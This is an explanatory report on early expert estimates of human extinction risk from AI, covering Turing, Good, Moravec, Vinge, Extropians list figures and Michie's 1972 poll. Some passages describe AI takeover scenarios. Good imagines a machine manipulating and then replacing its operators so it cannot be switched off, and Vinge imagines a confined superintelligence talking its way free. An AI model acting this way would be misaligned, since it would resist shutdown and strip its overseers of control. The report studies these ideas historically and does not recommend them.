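# Early Expert Estimates of Human Extinction Risk from Advanced AI

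## What an estimate of extinction risk says

An estimate of extinction risk is a probability that humanity will die out. Before 2005 a handful of scientists, philosophers and engineers published such figures, and several of them counted intelligent machines among the dangers. Two of the figures became well known as a pair. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, cited both in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine. He reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

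Few others were doing this work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained in *Existential Risks* (2002) that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) cite only a few overall figures from before 2005 for humanity's survival, chiefly those of Leslie, Bostrom, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and the astronomer Martin Rees. The earliest estimate they cite for AI dates from 2008.

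The two estimates in Joy's sentence are compatible, though one sounds pessimistic and the other optimistic. A chance of survival above 50 percent is a risk below 50 percent, so a risk of 40 percent would fit both. Whether the two men disagreed depends on details Joy left out. He gave no period, and a 30 percent risk over the next century is far more alarming than the same risk over the next thousand years. He also didn't explain what "making it through" means for people who merge with machines, the future Kurzweil hoped for. Joy did not offer either figure as an estimate for AI alone. He introduced them with a question about nuclear weapons and "all of these technologies", by which he meant genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. He warned that both figures omit the "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction".

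### The four parts of an estimate

An estimate like Leslie's or Kurzweil's has a definite meaning only if its author specifies four things: the event, its cause, the horizon (the period the estimate covers) and any condition it depends on. Many authors specify only some of these. Michael Aird, who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates (last updated in May 2023), warns users that it is often hard to tell what an estimator was estimating, or under what assumptions.

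The event being estimated causes the most confusion, because different disasters have similar names. Human extinction is the death of all humans, or their complete replacement. Existential catastrophe is a broader category. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and he sorted the possible outcomes into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people live on but never develop any further. A "shriek" is a future of technologically enhanced beings that realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one in which such beings slowly lose nearly everything we value. By this definition, a peaceful world that permanently stopped developing technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe.

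Takeover is a different outcome, in which machines gain lasting control of human affairs, whether or not anybody dies. Joy quoted a passage describing this from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions are better, until society is too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. The machines then control a living population without having seized power. Joy also cited a scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which robot industries compete for matter, energy and space and drive their prices beyond human reach. Biological humans die out because they can no longer afford to live, but intelligent life continues without them.

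People who agree on all the facts of Moravec's case can still disagree about whether it counts as extinction. Someone who cares about human beings will say it does, but someone who regards the robots as humanity's descendants may call it survival. Bostrom's wording refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it allows the second view if the robots' future is a good one.

The collapse of civilisation, finally, need not be permanent. Bostrom classed disasters from which humanity could recover as "endurable", however terrible, and gave as an example a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He was less sure about a nuclear war that threw the survivors back to stone-age conditions, since nobody knows how well such a population would hold out. The same outcome can therefore count under one heading and not under another:

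| Outcome | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine far cleverer than people kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machines run human affairs for good and people live on | No | Yes, if humanity's potential is lost | Yes |
| Machine descendants replace humans | Yes, unless the descendants count as survivors | Depends on the worth of their future | Yes |
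| Civilisation collapses and never recovers, but people live on | No | Yes | No |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers | No | No | No |

Even careful authors' estimates lose these distinctions when other people repeat them. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. A 2023 article by the data scientist Steven Stern, "Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?", examined that number critically, but its headline replaced existential catastrophe with extinction, a narrower event.

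An estimate also needs to state which causes it covers. Ord's 1 in 6 covers all causes together. Within it he gave AI 1 in 10, climate change 1 in 1,000 and asteroids 1 in a million, so a reader who took the 1 in 6 as his estimate for AI would overstate that risk by two thirds. An all-causes figure gives only an upper limit on the risk from AI. If an author puts the total at 30 percent without a breakdown, AI's share could be almost all of it or almost none. Even with a breakdown, the causes may be hard to separate because, as Beard and colleagues point out, a global catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong together: a triggering event, a failure that spreads around the world, and a lack of adequate precautions.

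The risk of extinction depends on the time horizon. If the risk is a constant 30 percent per century, the chance of surviving five centuries is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, so the risk over the whole period is about 83 percent. Conversely, a constant risk that totals 30 percent over five centuries is only about 7 percent per century. But the risk may not be constant. If a new technology is most dangerous in the decades around its arrival, most of a five-century risk could fall within one lifetime, and the risk for a single century cannot be calculated from the total. Without a time horizon, the question is uninteresting, because a species that never leaves its planet will die with it. According to Joy, humanity will almost certainly have to leave Earth within five billion years.

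Conditions are the easiest part of an estimate to overlook. "If someone builds a superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 20 percent" and "the chance of extinction from superintelligence is 20 percent" sound alike. (A superintelligence is a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work.) But if there is only a 50 percent chance that anyone builds one within the period, the first statement implies a risk of 10 percent. Other conditions are often left unstated. An estimator has to assume something about how hard people will try to avoid the disaster, and Beard and colleagues take the usual assumption to be "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing the risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this overstates the danger in most cases, because it leaves out safeguards that nobody has invented yet, although economic growth could also make the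 world more fragile. If people believe a frightening estimate, they may also take precautions that make it wrong.

### Probability without a record

Even when an author has fixed all four parts, it is not obvious what "30 percent" means for something that has never happened. The traditional answer is that a probability is a frequency. A fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on three because, over many rolls, about a sixth of them come up three. Tomorrow will happen only once, but as Stern explains, one can test a weather forecaster by gathering all the days given a 1 in 6 chance of rain and checking whether it rained on about a sixth of them.

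Asteroids allow something close to this. They have struck the Earth and the Moon many times and left craters that scientists can count. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. A body would probably have to be larger to wipe out humanity, perhaps three to ten kilometres across. Scientists can use the record of smaller impacts to help estimate how often that happens, because it shows how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. In 2022 the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the Moon's history to calculate that the chance of an extinction-level hit in the next century is about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure for extinction by asteroid is 300 times higher, so estimates still depend a good deal on judgment even when the record is good.

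Short records mislead about rare events. If asteroids of a given size strike once in 250 years on average, a century of observation will most likely contain no strikes, and anyone who counted only strikes would underestimate the danger. Beard and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to count near misses as well. Another gap in the record has no such simple remedy, because a catastrophe that would have prevented humans from existing cannot appear in humanity's past, however common such catastrophes are on planets like this one. Bostrom therefore cautions against treating humanity's long survival as proof that it is hard to wipe out.

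Researchers can use craters to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, but they have no comparable record, even of smaller events, for machines destroying or displacing humanity. Beard and colleagues mention one researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, who extrapolated from past failures of AI systems to future ones but did not give a probability. All the sources on AI in their review relied at least partly on opinion, as did 45 percent of the 66 sources overall.

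Such opinions are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows. For example, before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation lowered the chance of destroying the world to three in a million. Such a fire was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people who ran it did not yet know this and people have to decide based on what they know.

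A subjective probability is more than a mood, since the person who holds it should be able to give reasons for it, and others can challenge those reasons. Checking the probability itself is much harder. A common way to find out what someone believes is to offer a bet, but this does not work for extinction. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on it, because nobody could collect the winnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* raise the related difficulty that a bet cannot reveal a person's probability for an event nobody can verify, so an account of probability in terms of betting is incomplete. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked its users about human extinction anyway, and requests that they answer in good faith.

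Nobody can check these estimates against outcomes afterwards, either. Stern distinguishes between calibration, which is whether the numbers are right, and discrimination, which is whether more likely outcomes get higher numbers than less likely ones. He sees no basis for thinking Ord's numbers are well calibrated, and suggests reading them as a ranking of dangers. But he disagrees with the ranking too, and would place extinction by AI much lower than Ord does. No observation so far can settle their disagreement. A single figure for all causes, such as those Joy quoted, cannot be read even as a ranking, because it does not separate one danger from another.

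### Bayes's rule

People who hold subjective probabilities can still be held to rules about changing them. The main one bears the name of the English statistician Thomas Bayes. It connects the prior, a person's probability before some piece of evidence comes in, with the posterior, the probability after taking that evidence into account. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 percent, for instance, is odds of 1 to 4, because 20 stands to 80 as 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

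posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses the example of a medical test. In a group of patients, there is one sick person for every four healthy ones. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4 that a patient who tests positive is sick. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts these odds to a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 such patients, 20 are sick and 80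 are healthy. The test comes back positive for 18 of the sick and 24 of the healthy, so 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are sick.

The patient's final probability of having the illness depends heavily on the prior. If only one person in 100 had the illness, the prior odds would be 1 to 99, and the same positive result would raise them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent. Two doctors could agree on everything about the test and still reach 43 percent and 3 percent because they disagree about how common the illness is. More evidence would bring their estimates together, and after eight independent positive results both would be more than 98 percent sure. Beard and colleagues observe that this is why the exact prior makes little difference in most sciences, but that it matters far more in the study of existential risk, where there is so little evidence to add.

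## Forecasts of machine takeover from Turing to Yudkowsky, mostly without probabilities

Before 2005, writers whose main worry was intelligent machines seldom put a number on the danger. They described how machines might take over and often predicted when, but they either described the likelihood in words such as "probable" or didn't address it. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser writing as lukeprog (2012), traced the worry to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy every one of them.

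### Turing's broadcasts of 1951

Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, took up Butler's prediction in two talks for BBC radio. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* he described a machine that could learn. It would record its choices and their results, and when it had to choose again it would look up similar situations and favour what had worked. A schoolmaster would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing saw no reason why a fairly simple machine could not become much more elaborate this way.

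Turing thought it probable that, once this method had started, machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, as described in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He forecast takeover but not extinction, since he did not say what would happen to people afterwards. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

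In the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said he thought that by the end of the century a machine would probably be able to answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a human being. He was much vaguer about when machines might surpass us. He said that pigs or rats could in theory surpass us too, but that nobody worries about this because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was closer: "If it comes at all it will almost certainly be within the next millennium".

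The "almost certainly" in that sentence applies only to the timing. Someone could agree with the sentence whether they gave machines a 5 percent or a 95 percent chance of ever surpassing us.

### Wiener on machines that do as they are told

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described a different route to disaster in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (*Science*, 1960). A machine with no wish to rule could pursue the goal people gave it so fast that they notice a mistake only when it is too late to correct it. Wiener therefore urged people to make quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. In his example, a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games may sacrifice the nation to win on points if the scoring rules leave out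 something its owners care about. He gave no date or probability.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked under Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, supplied the argument that most later writers started from. He first sketched it in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the result would be either Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

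The famous version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Its argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
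4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people will therefore never have to invent anything again, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to fault, because the third follows from the definition. The fourth needs a further assumption about how quickly the improvements come and how large they are. If the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits into four years, however many machines it contains. But if each improvement is half the size of the last, with the second machine 10 percent better than the first and the third 5 percent better than the second, no machine will ever be more than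 about 21 percent better than the first. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not determine which series is realistic.

The mathematician John von Neumann had already suggested in lectures in 1949 that there might be a threshold of complexity for machines. According to the passages that lukeprog quotes, he thought machines below it could build only machines simpler than themselves, whereas above it the process could become "explosive".

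Good also had to explain why anyone would build such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by the usual method. In a passage quoted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one at all, they could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. On this view, machines that far surpass us would soon follow machines that equal us.

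Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a probability above 50 percent. The deadline made the forecast checkable, and the century ended without such a machine. He gave no similar estimate of the chance that the machine would do harm.

### Survival, docility and the off switch

Good's 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Taken literally, this means that humanity will not survive unless it builds such a machine soon. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who visited Good's friends and colleagues after his death, links the claim to the nuclear arms race and other troubles of the early 1960s, and to Good's wartime experience of computers that helped defeat Germany.

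Barrat points out that people who quote the paper usually leave out both this opening sentence and the condition about docility. Without the condition, the argument sounds like a promise that machines will take care of everything. Good did not resolve a problem with the condition, which is that people are to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but can trust its answer only if it is already docile. The advice could help them keep control of a machine that was already well disposed, but it could not make a hostile one safe.

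In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He wrote that even if the chance of getting such a machine soon was small, the repercussions "would be so enormous, good or bad", that people should already be considering them. He hoped that they would have discussed the implications and safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

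In the same article, Good addressed the suggestion, which Turing had made in passing in 1951, that people could keep a machine under control by turning off the power. Good imagined that the machine could first recommend which operators to appoint, advise paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed. The early steps are all advice that a sensible employer might take. Good concluded that people should watch a machine's motivation, as they should a politician's.

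### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good had become much gloomier by the end of his life, judging by a short third-person autobiography he submitted when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. He did not read it out at the ceremony, but his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, who published part of it. There Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He also wrote that, because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over, and that he "thinks we are lemmings".

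The IEEE Computer Society's published profile, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, does not contain the remark, so the story depends on the document that Barrat saw. Barrat's account is fairly reliable for its kind, since he quotes the text and says where he got it. Good's wording is cautious, however. He only "suspects" that the word should change, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that humanity will die out.

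Good's reason also had a precedent. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, that a country which let a superhuman machine make its decisions would dominate the others, so every major nation would have to choose between surrendering control to a machine and submitting to a rival that had done so. If this is right, takeover is likely even if everyone sees the danger. But the argument does not show that the machines would then kill anybody, and Good did not explain why he expected takeover to lead to extinction.

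Good gave no probability in the passage about extinction, though he would have had no objection in principle to doing so. He was a lifelong Bayesian, and a friend told Barrat that late in life Good put the probability of God's existence at 0.1.

### Moravec's heirs

Good wrote of the replacement of humanity as a disaster to avoid, but the roboticist Hans Moravec expected it and did not much mind. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec still described computers as "much stupider than people in most areas". In *Mind Children* (1988) he forecast that supercomputers would match the power of a human brain by 2010 and personal computers by 2030, and in *Robot* (1999) he expected robots as intelligent as people by about 2040. He thought machines would replace people by outcompeting them. He wrote in 1988 that even machines only as clever as human beings would have "enormous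 advantages in competitive situations". The scenario that Joy later cited, in which robot industries price humans out of existence, is a detailed example of such competition.

Moravec granted that such machines "threaten our existence" and asked why anyone should rush to build them. In a passage quoted by lukeprog, he answered that we have very little choice. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun will sooner or later destroy a culture that stands still, while a larger and more capable culture can detect and deal with more of these dangers. He wrote that "by growing rapidly enough, a culture has a finite chance of surviving forever."

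The mathematics behind that last sentence is sound, if "finite" means greater than zero, as it does here. If the risk of destruction stays at 10 percent per century, the chance of surviving falls below 1 percent after 44 centuries and keeps falling towards zero. But if growth halves the risk every century, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 percent.

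This calculation, however, is about the survival of a culture, and Moravec did not require its members to be human. He regarded the machines as humanity's children, who would carry on its culture, and thought that humans should eventually make way for them. The same forecast can yield very different probabilities of extinction, depending on whether such heirs count as survivors. Two forecasters might both give a 90 percent chance that robots will have replaced biological humans by 2200, and a 5 percent chance that some other disaster will have destroyed both humans and robots. If only one of them counts the robots as survivors, that forecaster will report a 5 percent risk of extinction and the other will report 95 percent.

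Some people would want to know whether the robots were conscious before choosing between the two figures. Good, who wanted machines to serve people, had raised this question in 1970. He wrote that if machines cannot be conscious, a world of machines without people would be a "zombie world", complex and interesting but pointless, because no one would be there to be interested. He valued such a world at exactly zero, but put many past human societies below zero because most people in them had lived in misery.

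### Vinge, Warwick and de Garis

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He took the word "singularity" from a remark by von Neumann about accelerating progress. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essential element.

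Vinge listed physical extinction as one of several possible outcomes of the end of the human era, but did not say how likely it was. In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he compared the change to the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom, when some animals did well and others died out.

Vinge argued that people could not rely on locking the machine up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house and able to speak only to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within some years of their own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the jailers' time. The argument is similar to Good's story of the operators, but relies on the machine's speed rather than its guile. It supports the claim that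 a superintelligence could escape, but does not help estimate whether it would want to.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, wrote as if machine takeover were certain. His book *March of the Machines* (1997) is subtitled "Why the New Race Will Rule the World". He argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans will dominate humans. In his picture of 2050, machines rule and some people are still alive to work for them, which this report classes as takeover without extinction. The comparison with animals is weaker than Warwick suggested, because humans evolved to compete for food and territory before they became clever, and nobody has to build machines that compete in this way.

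Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, wrote from the 1990s about a coming conflict over "artilects", his word for artificial intellects vastly superior to people. The Cosmists would want to build them, and the Terrans would be ready to fight to stop it. He expected the war to start before the machines took over, in the second half of the twenty-first century, and to kill billions. An estimate of the risk from AI could reasonably include or exclude this war, since it would be fought over AI but humans would do the killing.

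### Two figures from the Extropians list

Some people did give probabilities in informal writing in the 1990s. The Extropians mailing list started in 1991 for people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition, and many of the ideas in later work on superintelligence first appeared there. Eliezer Yudkowsky was then a young contributor who wanted to build a self-improving AI. In March 1999 he told the list that "predicting our treatment at the hands of the Powers is a fifty-fifty coinflip". "Powers" was the list's word for superintelligences.

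This is a probability for AI alone, nine years older than the earliest one that Beard and colleagues cite. It applies only if the Powers come to exist, and it concerns how they would treat us. Bad treatment would not necessarily mean death. Yudkowsky's next words are "I just don't know", which suggests that he was using 50 percent to express ignorance.

He added that, after allowing for the preconditions, the chance of a happy outcome from this coinflip was about ten times that of all other happy outcomes combined. Even if he had been certain that events would reach the coinflip, the AI route would have contributed a 50 percent chance of a happy ending and all other routes about 5 percent, for a maximum of about 55 percent. This suggests that Yudkowsky in 1999 saw at least a 45 percent chance that things would go badly, though not that he put the chance of extinction that high.

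Billy Brown, replying on the list on 26 March 1999, was less gloomy about the alternatives. He gave humanity "a very good chance" of surviving the arrival of very advanced technology even without an early success in AI. He said he had reached the same conclusion as Yudkowsky from a completely different direction.

The second figure comes from the late-1999 thread *The next 100 months*. One participant put humanity's odds of surviving a singularity at "significantly lower than a coin flip", and thought it more than 99 percent likely that people would matter no more to a Power than virus particles matter to people. Someone replied "I honestly don't know", and would not put the probability "at lower than 10%, or higher than 60%". That range could describe either humanity's chance of surviving or the chance that a Power would find humanity insignificant. Only the first reading makes it an estimate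 of survival, implying a 40 to 90 percent chance that humanity would not survive.

These figures were passing remarks in an argument about what to build first, and nobody on the list set out a calculation behind them. Other figures may exist, because the list's earliest years are still private and SL4, a later list where Yudkowsky was a leading voice, has a large archive. No comparable figure from before 2005 has come to light on SL4.

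Yudkowsky did not refine his coinflip estimate because he thought people should create an AI as fast as possible "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence". He expected delay to greatly increase the probability of "a killing war", perhaps with weapons based on nanotechnology. If humanity has only a 5 percent chance of surviving without AI, creating one is a good bet whether its chance of being friendly is 20 percent or 80 percent. Good's opening sentence of 1965 and Moravec's case for rushing ahead rest on the same reasoning, that the danger of going without the machines is so great that the danger from them need not be known exactly. The argument fails if the other dangers are smaller than these writers supposed, or if waiting would make the machine much safer.

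Yudkowsky's work soon moved towards that second possibility. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) examines at length how to design a self-improving machine that remains benevolent, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) discusses what such a machine should aim at. If good design can change the odds, the probability depends on how much of this work people do before such a machine is built, so a fixed figure such as 50 percent is no longer much use.

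### Why dates came more easily than risks

Forecasters could get a date from a trend, using a calculation that anyone can repeat and whose parts anyone can dispute. Turing estimated that imitating a brain would probably take a machine with at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester computer, then one of the most advanced in the world. Moravec compared the work done by the retina with that of computer programs for similar tasks, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and used the falling price of computing to estimate when a machine that powerful would become affordable.

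The results were still often wrong. In 1962, according to the IEEE Computer Society, Good speculated that by 1978 computers would run at ten billion pulses per second, and that a machine of a million units might then be large enough to model the cerebral cortex. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1978, ran at 80 million cycles per second, less than a hundredth of that speed. Hardware is also only part of the problem. Turing compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer has no paper, and would not know what to write on it anyway. Hardware trends help predict only when the first of these problems will be solved.

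These writers had no trend from which to forecast how the machines would behave, because no machine of the relevant kind had yet existed. Several also had a principled reason to think they could not predict it. Turing compared programming a learning machine to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom lukeprog also quotes, thought it unlikely that a "merely intelligent man" could predict what an ultraintelligent device would do, though he found the temptation to speculate irresistible. Vinge called what lies beyond the singularity completely unknowable.

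Taken strictly, that view means we know nothing about how the machines will behave, so we have no grounds for saying that they will probably kill us or that they probably won't. Yudkowsky's coinflip is one way to turn such ignorance into a number, but the number depends on how one divides up the possibilities. With two outcomes, good treatment and bad, each gets 50 percent. If the outcomes are instead kindness, indifference and hostility, each gets a third, and the risk rises to 67 percent without any new evidence if indifference is as deadly as hostility.

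## The 1972 poll of computer scientists on machine takeover

Turing, Wiener and Good had each given only their own opinions, but in 1972 Donald Michie, who directed a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

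### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie was a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where he was close friends with Good, and later became a geneticist. By August 1970 he was working in machine intelligence, and he began asking the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, to support a conference on the field's dangers. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses the foundation's records and Michie's papers to reconstruct what followed. Michie first planned to call the conference "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time it took place, the title referred to "social implications", a more neutral term that did not assign responsibility to anyone.

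Ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, from 11 to 15 June 1972. Five were academics: Michie; Cordell Green and John McCarthy of Stanford; Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London; and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University. The others worked for companies: Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM, Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh for the Bank of Scotland. Michie invited Balfour, the only one from outside computing, as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came, but the organisers gave her no place on the panel. William Olson, the villa's director, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

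Michie gave the participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked how many years it would take to build machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", on a scale from five to fifty. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, improve or stay the same, and how great the risk was of an ultimate "take-over". He could then have seen whether five days of discussion had changed anyone's mind, but neither Powell nor Michie's later article gives the answers.

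The group's fears are better documented, because Green wrote an outline of the discussion. The group feared that people might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Automatic networks might run cities without regard for human values. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or help a democratic majority watch and coerce everyone else, and countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it. The group also discussed people merging with computers into "mixed societies", which Green did not list among the risks but marked as "controversial as to whether good or bad".

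None of these dangers requires a machine that wants power. The loss of control Green described closely resembles the one in the Kaczynski passage that Joy quoted.

### The answers

Michie reported the wider poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature* on 23 February 1973. He described the sixty-seven respondents as computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself. He very likely did, since Powell identifies the questionnaire as the one he had used at the villa.

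Michie graphed the forecasts but gave no counts for the takeover answers. He wrote that "about half" of those who replied chose "negligible" and "most of the remainder" chose "substantial", with "a few voting for 'overwhelming'". Most respondents also thought that achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

More exact numbers for the timelines come from Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, a conference paper that reprinted results of the poll in a table. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, converted the table's figures for adult human-level machines into percentages:

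| Time until machines reach adult human intelligence | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 percent, presumably because of rounding. AI Impacts describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so few people can have chosen less than 20 years.

Some accounts give the number of respondents as sixty-three rather than sixty-seven. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, uses the lower figure for the timelines without explaining the difference. The likeliest explanation is that four people did not answer the timeline question. Michie limited his summary of the takeover answers to "those replying", so some people evidently left questions blank. Grace also points out that, because of the reprint, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection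 of AI predictions listed the poll twice, once under Michie's name and once under Firschein's.

The researchers in Michie's poll were more cautious about dates than early enthusiasts such as Good, who had predicted in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. Their median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace notes that nearly all later surveys up to 2015 gave shorter medians, typically 30 to 40 years. Part of the difference may come from the poll's format. It apparently offered only five options, so someone who expected such machines in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50.

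The poll is therefore weak evidence that people in the field worried about takeover because they expected it soon. If "ultimate" takeover requires at least human-level machines, the 42 percent who expected those after 2022 must have thought any danger they saw was distant. Michie did not report a cross-tabulation of the two questions, which would have shown whether the people with the shortest timelines were the most worried.

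### Converting the answers into probabilities

The three words respondents could choose from are hard to turn into numbers. A respondent who put the risk at 3 percent might have called it negligible because it was small, or substantial because so much was at stake. "Risk" can mean the chance of a bad event, or that chance combined with how bad the event would be, and Michie's summary does not make clear which he meant.

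Suppose that half the respondents meant 1 percent, 5 percent said "overwhelming" and meant 90 percent, and the rest said "substantial". The average estimate would be about 10 percent if "substantial" meant 10 percent, and 23 percent if it meant 40 percent. Michie's words fit both readings, as well as some more unusual ones.

The median is even less certain. About half the answers were "negligible", so the middle answer was close to the border between the two most common categories. If one or two people had answered differently, the median could have moved from a risk not worth considering to one that called for action.

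The question also gave no time frame, since "ultimate" could mean the next fifty years or the next thousand. Muehlhauser notes that respondents do not seem to have given confidence levels for their timelines either. Someone who chose 50 years may have thought the machines were more likely than not to exist by then, or nearly certain to, so nobody can combine the answers to the two questions into a probability of takeover by a given date.

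It is also unclear what event the respondents had in mind. Even a precise answer would have been an estimate of takeover, not of extinction. "Takeover" could also mean something much milder. In IEEE Spectrum (1974), a magazine for engineers, Firschein and his co-authors used "machine takeover of human tasks" to mean machines doing people's work. Michie's phrase, takeover "of human affairs", suggests something larger, but a respondent could have pictured anything from a robot coup to a city whose residents no longer understood the computers that ran its banks and sewers. Michie's article described the second of these as a danger the Serbelloni group had considered.

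This ambiguity may help explain why most respondents expected human culture to benefit even though about half of them saw more than a negligible risk of takeover. The two opinions are consistent in any case, since a person who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of disaster can still expect things to go well.

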